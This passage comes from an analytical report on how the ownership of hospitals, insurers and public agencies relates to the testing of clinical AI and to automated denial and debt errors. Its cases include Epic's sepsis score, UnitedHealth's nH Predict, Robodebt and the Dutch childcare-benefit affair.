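where *n* is the number of hospitals, *m* the number per chain, and *ρ* (rho) how closely hospitals in one chain resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical answers. Suppose the 150 for-profit AI users came in chains of 30 with a *ρ* of 0.5. They would be worth about 10 independent answers. The margin of error around 83% would be about 24 points either way, instead of 6, and would easily include the non-profit figure of 72%. It would come close to the government figure of 53%. The chain size and *ρ* are invented, but Chang and colleagues don't mention any allowance for chains in their significance tests.

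A chain's answer may still be true. Having one central team test every model is efficient, and supporters of private ownership would expect a well-funded company to do it. But the survey question accepts data from the "hospital or health system". A chain can therefore test a model once on patients from all its hospitals and report that every hospital has evaluated it, even if the model performs badly at one of them.

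### Why surveys seem to disagree about for-profit hospitals

Some studies find that for-profit hospitals use AI heavily and others find that they hardly use it, mostly because the studies counted different things.

| Study | What counted as use | For-profit hospitals compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, 2024 survey | Any predictive model shown in the record system or opened from it | 69%; government 44%, non-profit 80% |
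| Huang and colleagues, 2023 and 2024 | Any predictive model in the record system, after adjustment | 8.5 points below government |
| Everson and colleagues, 2024 | Generative AI built into the record system | 6.5%; government 17%, non-profit 41% |
| Friebel and colleagues, 2024 | At least one AI application fully integrated, after adjustment | Private equity 33%, other for-profits 9%; government and non-profit together 32% |
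| Richwine and colleagues, 2025 | Any predictive or generative AI, inside or outside the record system, after adjustment | No clear difference from government |

Chang and colleagues used the broadest definition of a predictive model. It includes older statistical scores such as APACHE IV, which estimates how ill an intensive-care patient is, so a hospital could count as a user without buying anything most people would call AI. Friebel and colleagues used a much narrower definition, which excluded hospitals that were piloting a tool or still expanding its use. A hospital with a sepsis alert on half its wards could count as a user in the first study but not the second.

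The comparison also depends on the year. In 2024 very few for-profit hospitals had generative AI in their record systems, but 51% said they planned to add it within a year, compared with about 20% of government and non-profit hospitals. By 2025 for-profit hospitals were about as likely as government ones to use generative AI. They probably carried out their plans, and because a few chains make those plans, many hospitals would have started using it at about the same time.

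For-profit hospitals also reported the most checking in the year they had the least generative AI. Some hospitals may be more cautious. Everson and colleagues looked at hospitals that were already using generative AI or planned to start within a year. Those that carried out all three kinds of check on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already than those that carried out only one. A third of hospitals with predictive models did none of the three checks on most of their models, and 28% of that third were already using generative AI.

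Of the five studies, only Friebel and colleagues' separates private equity from other for-profit owners. However, it groups public hospitals with non-profits, so it can't show how public hospitals compare. In Chang and colleagues' data, those two groups are 36 points apart on AI use. Non-profits are far more numerous, so the combined figure mostly describes them.

In the study, private-equity hospitals' lead over other for-profits in AI use comes from clinical AI, which 34.5% of private-equity hospitals and 7% of other for-profits had fully integrated. For operational uses such as billing and staffing, the figure was about 4% in both groups. The lead is not statistically clear once chain membership is taken into account. In that analysis, which also compared hospitals within the same region, the gap in the use of any AI was about 20 points, with a confidence interval from 3 points in favour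 of the other for-profits to 42 in favour of private equity. Removing hospitals that private-equity firms had once owned from the comparison group reduced the gap to 9 points, which was not significant. This suggests that hospitals private equity had bought and sold on were among those using the least AI, though the numbers are tiny.

Only 31% of private-equity hospitals and 25% of other for-profits answered the questions on AI use, compared with 58% of the government and non-profit group. Private-equity hospitals that answered were less likely to report regulatory or safety challenges with AI (50% against 71%). They may have had fewer problems, or fewer people looking for them. Friebel and colleagues did not analyse any questions about testing.

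### Epic's sepsis score

The surveys only count tests, but Epic's sepsis score shows what happens when hospitals skip them. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on before independent researchers had examined it.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis score in 2018. The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 50% and a perfect test 100%.

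In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own, better figures were not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. Both results could be correct, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have learned how well the score predicted billing codes for sepsis.

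Later tests of the same version elsewhere gave areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). A hospital could not have known which result to expect without running its own test.

In November 2022 Epic released a second version, described in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Hospitals train it on data from their own past patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis based on organ failure. In December 2022 Harris Health, a county-owned system in Houston, turned on the first version in all its hospitals, more than a year after the Michigan study was published.

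*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to the system's two emergency departments in 2023. The hospitals had collected data for quality assurance before the launch, but the published test covers patients treated while the alert was live. The alert fired in 7,183 visits, and 550 of those patients developed sepsis within the next six hours, the period Epic recommended. About one alert in 13 was therefore correct, and those 550 patients made up 14.7% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. Staff treated another 3,180 patients for sepsis without an alert.

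Over the whole hospital stay, the alert fired for 41.5% of patients with sepsis, but in half of these cases it came after sepsis began. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect the score did badly partly because their mostly Hispanic and Black patients differ from those Epic used to develop it. They did not measure whether the alert changed anyone's treatment or survival.

Harris Health, a county system, is an example for both sides of the argument about public ownership. It used a weak tool when a better one existed, but its doctors then measured the failure and published the results.

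The second version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had trained it on its own patients. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The hospitals differed a great deal:

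| Second version of the score | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | State university | Public university | Private non-profit | County |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

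The county hospital had the highest area under the curve and the state university the lowest, so ownership doesn't explain the differences. Wong and colleagues think the differences come from the patients. The model is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive at the emergency department than sepsis that develops in very ill patients on the wards, and the Michigan and Oregon hospitals treat more of those very ill patients.

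The third row shows why local testing matters even for a good model. In 10,000 visits like those at Michigan, about 410 patients would have sepsis. An alert at a score of 14 would catch about 246 of them (60%) and raise about 1,630 false alarms. Emory caught the same share at a score of 37. Emory would have sent its staff far more alerts if it had used Michigan's threshold, and Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's. A chain that tests a model once and sets one threshold for every hospital could make either mistake.

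The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients from the results because Epic advises against relying on the score at that point. These patients made up nearly a third of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

Epic told the researchers that by August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in real time, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues didn't report who owned the organisations still using the first version. Continuing to use a model that performed poorly in independent tests is a failure to correct a known problem, and the surveys have no question that would reveal it.

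Universities, county hospitals and non-profits ran all the tests described here. For-profit hospitals report the most testing, but they mostly use models from other vendors, so they may have had less reason to study this model. Whatever they learn about the models they use helps other hospitals only if they publish it.

### AI note-taking

The surveys are weakest on the most common use of AI, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. In 2025, 73% of American hospitals used such software and 77% used generative AI of some kind, according to Richwine and colleagues. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% had some from a third party rather than the supplier of their record system. The 2024 questions about testing covered only predictive models, and Richwine and colleagues' study of the 2025 survey doesn't cover testing, so these surveys don't show which owners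 check the notes.

Checking notes is harder than checking a sepsis score. A score can be checked against whether the patient develops sepsis, but someone has to compare a note with what was said in the room to find a missing symptom, one the patient never mentioned, or a wrong dose. A small review may also miss serious errors if they are rare. If one note in 100 contained a serious error, a hospital that checked 100 notes would have a 37% chance of finding none (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). It would need to check about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

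The surveys also leave out federal hospitals, including those run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In a preliminary memorandum in January 2026, the VA's inspector general, who audits the department, found that its health service had no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking or resolving the risks of generative AI. The service had authorised staff to use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' health information. The officials who led the authorisation had not coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

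This counts against both the resources argument and the case for public ownership. The VA is large, employs many data specialists and has a national centre for patient safety, yet it let staff use the tools without a system for catching the tools' errors. The memorandum described a missing process and did not count injured patients. It does show one advantage of public ownership, since an official inspector looked for the gap and published the finding while the tools were in use. Investor-owned chains have internal auditors, but patients can rarely read their reports.

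NHS England's guidance of April 2025 covers AI note-taking in hospitals and general practice. It says software that goes beyond transcription, for example by summarising a consultation, is likely to count as a medical device and must be registered as one. Organisations using the software have to do their own clinical safety and data-protection assessments, and clinicians have to check what it writes. The guidance applies to privately owned family doctors' practices as well as to state-owned trusts.

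Staff began using AI tools before the rules took effect. In June 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer warned NHS organisations that tools which failed to meet the standards were still in wide use. A doctor can start using a note-taking app on a phone without a purchase, a contract or anyone's approval, so a hospital may not know there is an app to test. Public ownership let NHS England send one warning to the whole service, but it did not stop the practice from spreading. American hospitals face the same problem, and surveys of their chief information officers miss any apps the officers don't know about.

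In January 2026 NHS England opened a national register of note-taking suppliers. The suppliers certify their own compliance, so a trust that buys from the register still has to do its own safety assessment.

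## Automated denials and debts: when an error saves the owner money

When an insurer's software wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer keeps the money it would have spent on the treatment. A benefits agency also gains when its software records a debt that a claimant doesn't owe. A hospital, by contrast, gains nothing from a wrong dose in an AI-written note. In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's prison model, a private contractor has to put effort into finding harmful savings, but these software faults produce them without any effort by the owner. If profit makes AI dangerous, we would expect private insurers to have left such faults uncorrected for longer than public agencies did.

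### What a wrong refusal is worth

American insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get their approval before treating a patient. It is common in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half the people on Medicare. The government pays these plans a fixed amount per member, so they keep whatever they don't spend on care.

Suppose a plan wrongly refuses a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy for a few weeks after hospital. Let *S* be what the plan saves, *a* the share of refusals that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed and *C* what a reversal costs the plan on top of the care itself. On average the plan gains

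(1 − *ar*)*S* − *arC*.

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), a stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 on average in 2023. A month of nursing visits at home costs about $2,000, so refusing a stay saves roughly $14,000 (*S*), although private plans negotiate their own prices. Patients appealed 18% of refusals in June 2024, and the plans reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. With a hypothetical *C* of $1,000, a wrong refusal saves the plan about $11,400 on average.

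| Refusals appealed | Gain if a reversal costs $1,000 | Gain if a reversal costs $20,000 | Reversal cost at which the gain is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $13,300 | $12,400 | $281,000 |
| 18% | $11,400 | $8,200 | $68,000 |
| 50% | $6,900 | −$2,200 | $15,500 |
| 90% | $1,200 | −$15,100 | $2,400 |

At the 2024 appeal rate, wrong refusals would stop being profitable only if each reversal cost the plan about $68,000. The plan can profit from them without anyone intending it. A fault that causes 1,000 wrong refusals a year saves the plan $11.4 million, and to fix it the plan would have to spend money finding it and then give up the savings. A fault that causes wrong approvals shows up as an expense, so someone looks for it.

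The calculation leaves out members who switch plans and patients who get sicker and cost more later. It also assumes that patients appeal wrong refusals no more often than correct ones. KFF points to another drawback of refusals for plans, which may explain why they reverse them so readily. If a plan upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. The plan avoids that risk by reversing the refusal at the first stage.

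### UnitedHealth's nursing-home algorithm

UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for several insurers, in 2020. naviHealth's nH Predict program uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need care. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a 2019 case in which the program projected 16.6 days in a nursing facility for a patient. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

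The family of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth let the program replace doctors' judgement. The "90% error rate" for which their complaint became known is the share of refusals reversed among the few that patients appealed. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies the central allegation. It told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the program guides families and providers on what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

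No court has decided who is right. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on the program's design, its review by an internal AI board, staff incentives and the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. The company may withhold the program's source code and underlying data, so the case may never establish exactly how it works. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case will not be ready for trial until about December 2027.

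### What the Senate and the inspector general found

For *Refusal of Recovery*, the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-hospital care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6% over the same period, while its rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

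The rise coincided with new automation and with naviHealth taking over these requests, but the staff did not prove that software caused it. In one UnitedHealthcare test, reviewers who used a new model refused more requests. According to the company's minutes, this was because the original reviewers had missed evidence, which could be true. Humana's refusals for long-term care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions for the human reviewers, so an insurer can evidently raise its refusal rate without an algorithm.

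There is better evidence of a financial motive. In a 2022 presentation, CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of hospital stays would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or $76 per approval. Its 225,000 refusals had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 per refusal. When CVS tested a model designed to maximise approvals, its analysts classed some of the results as "Mistake" approvals and warned about the effect on profit.

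In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed how machine learning might predict which refusals patients would appeal. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. The Senate staff suspected that the company cared mainly about the cases patients were likely to appeal. An insurer that approved only those cases would cut the appeal rate among its remaining refusals. In the table above, a fall in that rate from 18% to 5% makes each wrong refusal worth almost $2,000 more to the insurer.

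The health department's inspector general published newer figures in June 2026. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing in June 2024. The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of those, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed.

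Those reversals leave the true error rate very uncertain. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of refusals were wrong (18% × 95%). If every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong, the rate would be 99%. The insurers' association AHIP says many refusals result from incomplete paperwork, in which case a reversal may only mean that the missing form arrived. According to Healthcare Dive, the inspectors said they could not tell from their data which refusals were inappropriate.

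The inspectors found that for-profit plans refused 13% of skilled nursing requests and non-profit plans 8%, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* from LeadingAge, an association of care providers that had asked for the investigation. The inspectors thought financial incentives might explain part of the gap. Differences in patients may also contribute, since the comparison does not seem to adjust for them.

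The gap between groups of patients was much larger. Insurers refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in a nursing home and 11% of requests from everyone else. Some insurers argued that these residents could get enough therapy where they lived, or were too ill to benefit from daily sessions. That may be right for some, but frail residents, who often have dementia, are also among the least likely to contest a refusal.

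### Cigna's bulk refusals

Cigna's PxDx system is much simpler than nH Predict. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for that test or procedure, and a doctor then signs off the refusals. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in two months this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal, and most people won't spend hours disputing a small laboratory bill.

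Patients sued that July, alleging that Cigna's doctors refused claims in bulk without the individual review the patients' plans required. Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed parts of the case to proceed. But he accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had no standing to claim that PxDx had refused their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Refusal letters give patients little way of knowing what software, if any, was involved. Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Cigna had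 by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a later *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut. Neither case has produced a finding that Cigna broke the law through PxDx.

### Robodebt

Australia's government ran the scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

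If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, the system averaged the A$26,000 over the whole year and treated them as having hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed. They then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The system used simple averaging, not machine learning, and averaging gives the wrong fortnightly income for anyone with uneven earnings.

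A judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on it. The department did not challenge their decisions, which stayed unpublished, and kept issuing debts. Medicare Advantage plans similarly avoid an independent ruling when they reverse a refusal at the first stage of appeal. The government stopped using averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

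In the first settlement, in 2020, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million for the harm it had caused. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the total for that settlement at A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs.

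The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That works out at about A$3,800 each. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion, more than the government ever tried to collect unlawfully, so the errors saved money only until somebody enforced the law.

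### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a fraud-detection system called MiDAS in October 2013. It looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, sometimes by spreading a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding that no human had reviewed. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

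The agency later reviewed its findings. The system had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, but human involvement did not make the findings reliable. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were false accusations. MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, after lawyers for claimants had sued in federal court. It refunded about $21 million, and a court approved a further $20 million in compensation in January 2024, more than ten years after the launch.

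Machine learning played a part in the Dutch childcare-benefit affair. From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to select applications for closer checks, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then made the decisions. They stopped payments and demanded back a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. They had been doing this since before the model existed, and they also investigated all the parents who used a suspect childminding agency. The model helped choose the victims, but the harsh treatment came from the law and from officials, and the highest administrative court upheld it for years, until October 2019.

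A Dutch parliamentary inquiry called the childcare benefits affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The government has since recognised over 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000 in compensation. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million.

None of the three agencies had shareholders, but all had a budget motive. Australian ministers had counted Robodebt's expected savings in the national budget. The Dutch tax office expected its extra fraud checks to pay for themselves, and Michigan's penalties went into state funds. Politicians also gained from looking tough on fraud. An insurer can refuse to pay, but a public agency can also seize a person's tax refund, which makes it more dangerous in that respect.

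### WISeR: private reviewers for a public insurer

Traditional Medicare, the part that the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began requiring it for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The programme, WISeR, will run to the end of 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025). Six private contractors review the requests with AI, and a human clinician must review every refusal.

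CMS pays the contractors for refusals. Its *WISeR Payment Methodology* bases the fee on what Medicare usually spends on the item, and sets it to zero if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal. In the formula above, *C* is zero, because a contractor that loses a case gives up its fee but pays no penalty. On fees alone, a wrong refusal can never cost the contractor money, whatever the appeal rate, so the deterrent has to come from CMS's performance standards and the threat of losing the contract.

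Appeals will also be rare. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a provider can appeal only after performing the procedure and submitting a claim, which means risking the whole cost. Most will resubmit the request or give up.

In Texas, reviewers approved about 62% of requests at first, and physician review of the rest raised the total to 84%, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that failed the first stage (22 of every 38). That could mean physician review works as a check on a crude first stage, or that many patients waited unnecessarily. The figures cover a short period in one state. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%, although for a different mix of services.

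Doctors and patients soon complained about the trial, calling it "horrendous" to Tahir (2026) in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published by the office of Maria Cantwell, a Washington senator who opposes the programme, cites hospital association data showing longer waits at 16 hospitals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records and obtained about 1,000 pages. According to Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, the records show widespread delays and refusals, and reports of patient harm. Those reports are not confirmed cases, and the group criticised the programme from the start.

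The second batch of records is more telling because it contains the government's own complaints. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*). CMS was therefore monitoring its contractors within weeks of the launch, which the three agencies above did not do. But patients learned of the letters only in October, through the lawsuit. In June, members of the House of Representatives had asked CMS for each state's refusal and appeal rates, which are needed to estimate how often the contractors are wrong (Representative DelBene's office, 2026).

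### Motive, weakness or owner

| Case | Deployer | Software | What is established | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | For-profit insurer | Predictions from past patients | No ruling; lawsuit since 2023 | None |
| Cigna | For-profit insurer | Matching of codes | No ruling; lawsuit since 2023 | None |
| Other large Medicare Advantage insurers | Mostly for-profit | Mixed, with human reviewers | High refusal rates, error rate unknown | None |
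| Robodebt | State | Simple averaging | About 433,000 people; ended after 4 years | A$112 million interest, A$475 million for harm |
| Michigan | State | Fixed rules | About 44,000 false findings; automatic findings ended after 2 years | $20 million |
| Dutch childcare benefit | State | Self-learning model, with decisions by officials | Over 40,000 parents; lasted more than 10 years | At least €30,000 each |
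| WISeR | State, through private contractors | AI, with clinicians reviewing refusals | Delays and disputed refusals, error rate unknown | None |

Every proven case in the table involves a public agency, but that doesn't show that public owners are worse. Courts, auditors and parliaments have finished examining the three agencies, while the lawsuits against the two insurers have not reached trial. The proven cases do show that an organisation without shareholders can have a reason to leave an error alone when it saves money.

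All seven cases involve a budget motive, partly because they were chosen for it. That motive alone doesn't explain why the errors lasted. An insurer also saves money by refusing a healthy executive's operation, but the executive will probably fight the refusal. The people in these cases were recovering from a stroke, out of work or short of money, and often had to prove the software wrong without knowing how it worked. When few people appeal, the errors keep saving the owner money, so the budget motive and the low appeal rate together explain the harm better than the type of owner does. Ownership still has some effect. The 5-point gap between for-profit and non-profit plans suggests that investors strengthen the motive, and the state's powers to collect debts make its errors more damaging. Machine learning explains the least, because a division by 26 did as much damage as anything in the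 table.

Outsiders exposed nearly all of these errors. Journalists reported on nH Predict and PxDx before the lawsuits, and a Senate subcommittee obtained the insurers' internal figures. Legal aid lawyers brought the test cases that ended Robodebt, and claimants' lawyers did the same in Michigan. In the Netherlands, a parents' lawyer, two persistent members of parliament, and reporters from a newspaper and a television station exposed the errors. Public ownership helped most by speeding up disclosure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued CMS in March 2026 and had published the agency's records by September, whereas the Lokken plaintiffs were still arguing over UnitedHealth's documents more than two years after they sued.

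## What longer records of ownership and safety show

Most hospital AI is too new for anyone to have studied it before and after a change of owner. Hospitals, nursing homes and nuclear reactors have been changing owners for decades, and researchers have measured what happened to safety afterwards. These studies didn't cover AI, but they show how new owners treat work that protects people without bringing in money, and checking AI is that kind of work.

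The older research mostly compared hospitals with different owners at one point in time, and its results conflict. *Hospital ownership and quality of care* (Eggleston, Shen and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 31 studies of American hospitals and found that the combined estimate of ownership's effect depended on which studies were included. Whether for-profit and government hospitals looked worse than non-profits depended on the data, the period and the region. An earlier version of the paper traced most of the disagreement to how researchers analysed their data. Many of the studies also covered the same hospitals, so averaging their results counts some hospitals several times.

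Stronger studies track the same hospitals before and after they change owners. The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at those hospitals and subtracts the change over the same years at similar hospitals that kept their owner. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new treatment.

### Hospitals under private equity

Private-equity firms usually buy a hospital with borrowed money, load the debt onto it and sell it within three to seven years. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 American hospitals acquired by such firms with 259 that were not. It used Medicare claims to count falls, infections and other harms that patients suffered in hospital.

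Infections after surgery show how the method works. They rose from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 eligible stays at the private-equity hospitals and fell from 17.5 to 12.6 at the others:

(21.6 − 10.8) − (12.6 − 17.5) = 15.7 more infections per 10,000.

Adjusting for patients' characteristics changed this only to 16.0. But relatively few patients had these operations, so the confidence interval runs from 2.3 fewer to 34.2 more, and the rise could be due to chance.

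The result for all harms combined is firmer. Private-equity hospitals had 4.6 more harms per 10,000 stays (confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2), a rise of 25.4% from a starting rate of about 18. Falls rose by 27%, and bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into a large vein) rose by 38% even though the hospitals put in 16% fewer lines.

Deaths in hospital fell by 0.2 percentage points, but there was no clear difference in deaths 30 days after discharge. Kannan and colleagues suspect that the hospitals were treating healthier people, since their patients became a little younger and were less often poor. The hospitals also transferred 12% more patients to other hospitals, and some of the sickest may have died there.

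The study's main weakness is that private-equity firms choose which hospitals to buy, perhaps for reasons that also affect safety. Each comparison hospital had the same type of owner as the hospital it was matched with, so the study compares private equity with other owners, not private ownership with state ownership. It leaves out the biggest private-equity hospital purchase, HCA in 2006, because the sale came before the Medicare data began.

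La Forgia and McDevitt warned in the *AMA Journal of Ethics* that flawed reasoning and cherry-picked findings about private equity could mislead the public. Bruch, Kannan and Song replied in *Response to “How Should We Assess Quality of Health Care Services”* (2025) that La Forgia and McDevitt's own article had those faults. McDevitt had earlier worked on Cerullo, Yang and colleagues' *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (2022), which had mixed results, including fewer deaths among heart-attack patients at private-equity hospitals. Kannan and colleagues think healthier patients could also explain that result.

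A 2025 follow-up compared emergency departments and intensive care units at 49 private-equity hospitals with those at 293 other hospitals, according to HealthDay's *Drop in hospital salaries, staffing reported after private equity acquisitions* (2025). The private-equity hospitals cut staff and salaries in both types of unit. Deaths rose in their emergency departments but not significantly in intensive care, as Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports. Both also transferred more patients, especially sicker ones, which again makes the death counts harder to interpret. Zirui Song, who worked on both studies, told Harvard Medical School that cutting staff in these units often means "cutting the capacity to take care of people".

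Private equity has not made every kind of care worse. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private-equity firms bought primary care practices, and slightly fewer emergency visits. The age and risk of the practices' patients did not change noticeably. By contrast, *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) found that 66 private-equity purchases of hospitals reduced the hospitals' share of births to mothers on Medicaid by 12%.

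### Nursing homes and distance

If new owners take healthier patients, the figures can hide a rise in deaths caused by worse care. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem in American nursing homes. Between 2000 and 2017, private-equity firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit homes. With ordinary difference-in-differences, the estimated rise in the death rate during a short stay or the 90 days after it was 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%.

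The researchers then compared patients by how far they lived from homes owned by private-equity firms. People usually go to a home near where they live, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private-equity firm has little to do with how ill they are, so this is a little like assigning patients to homes at random. By this comparison, private-equity ownership raised deaths by 11%. If 0.3 points is about 2% of the average, roughly 15% of patients died within the period, so an 11% rise means one or two more deaths per 100 patients.

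The distance method corrects for patients' choice of home but not fully for firms' choice of which homes to buy. Its result applies most directly to patients who went to a private-equity home because it was close, although a further analysis found a similar average effect for all patients in the sample. Every home in the study was for-profit, so this study too compares one kind of investor with another.

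Gupta and colleagues also looked for causes. Nursing assistants, who help residents move, eat and wash, worked 3% fewer hours per patient-day. The homes added registered nurses for the sickest patients and seem to have maintained their care. The extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients. Interest payments rose by more than 200%. Quality fell most in homes that had more debt and in homes that got more of their income from Medicare.

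Other studies that Gupta and colleagues review found less harm from private-equity ownership. A study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence of a decline, though it did not look at deaths. Another found that private-equity owners increased nursing time where homes competed and reduced it where a few homes dominated the market. During the Covid-19 pandemic, private-equity homes did as well as others or better.

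### Outsourcing in the NHS

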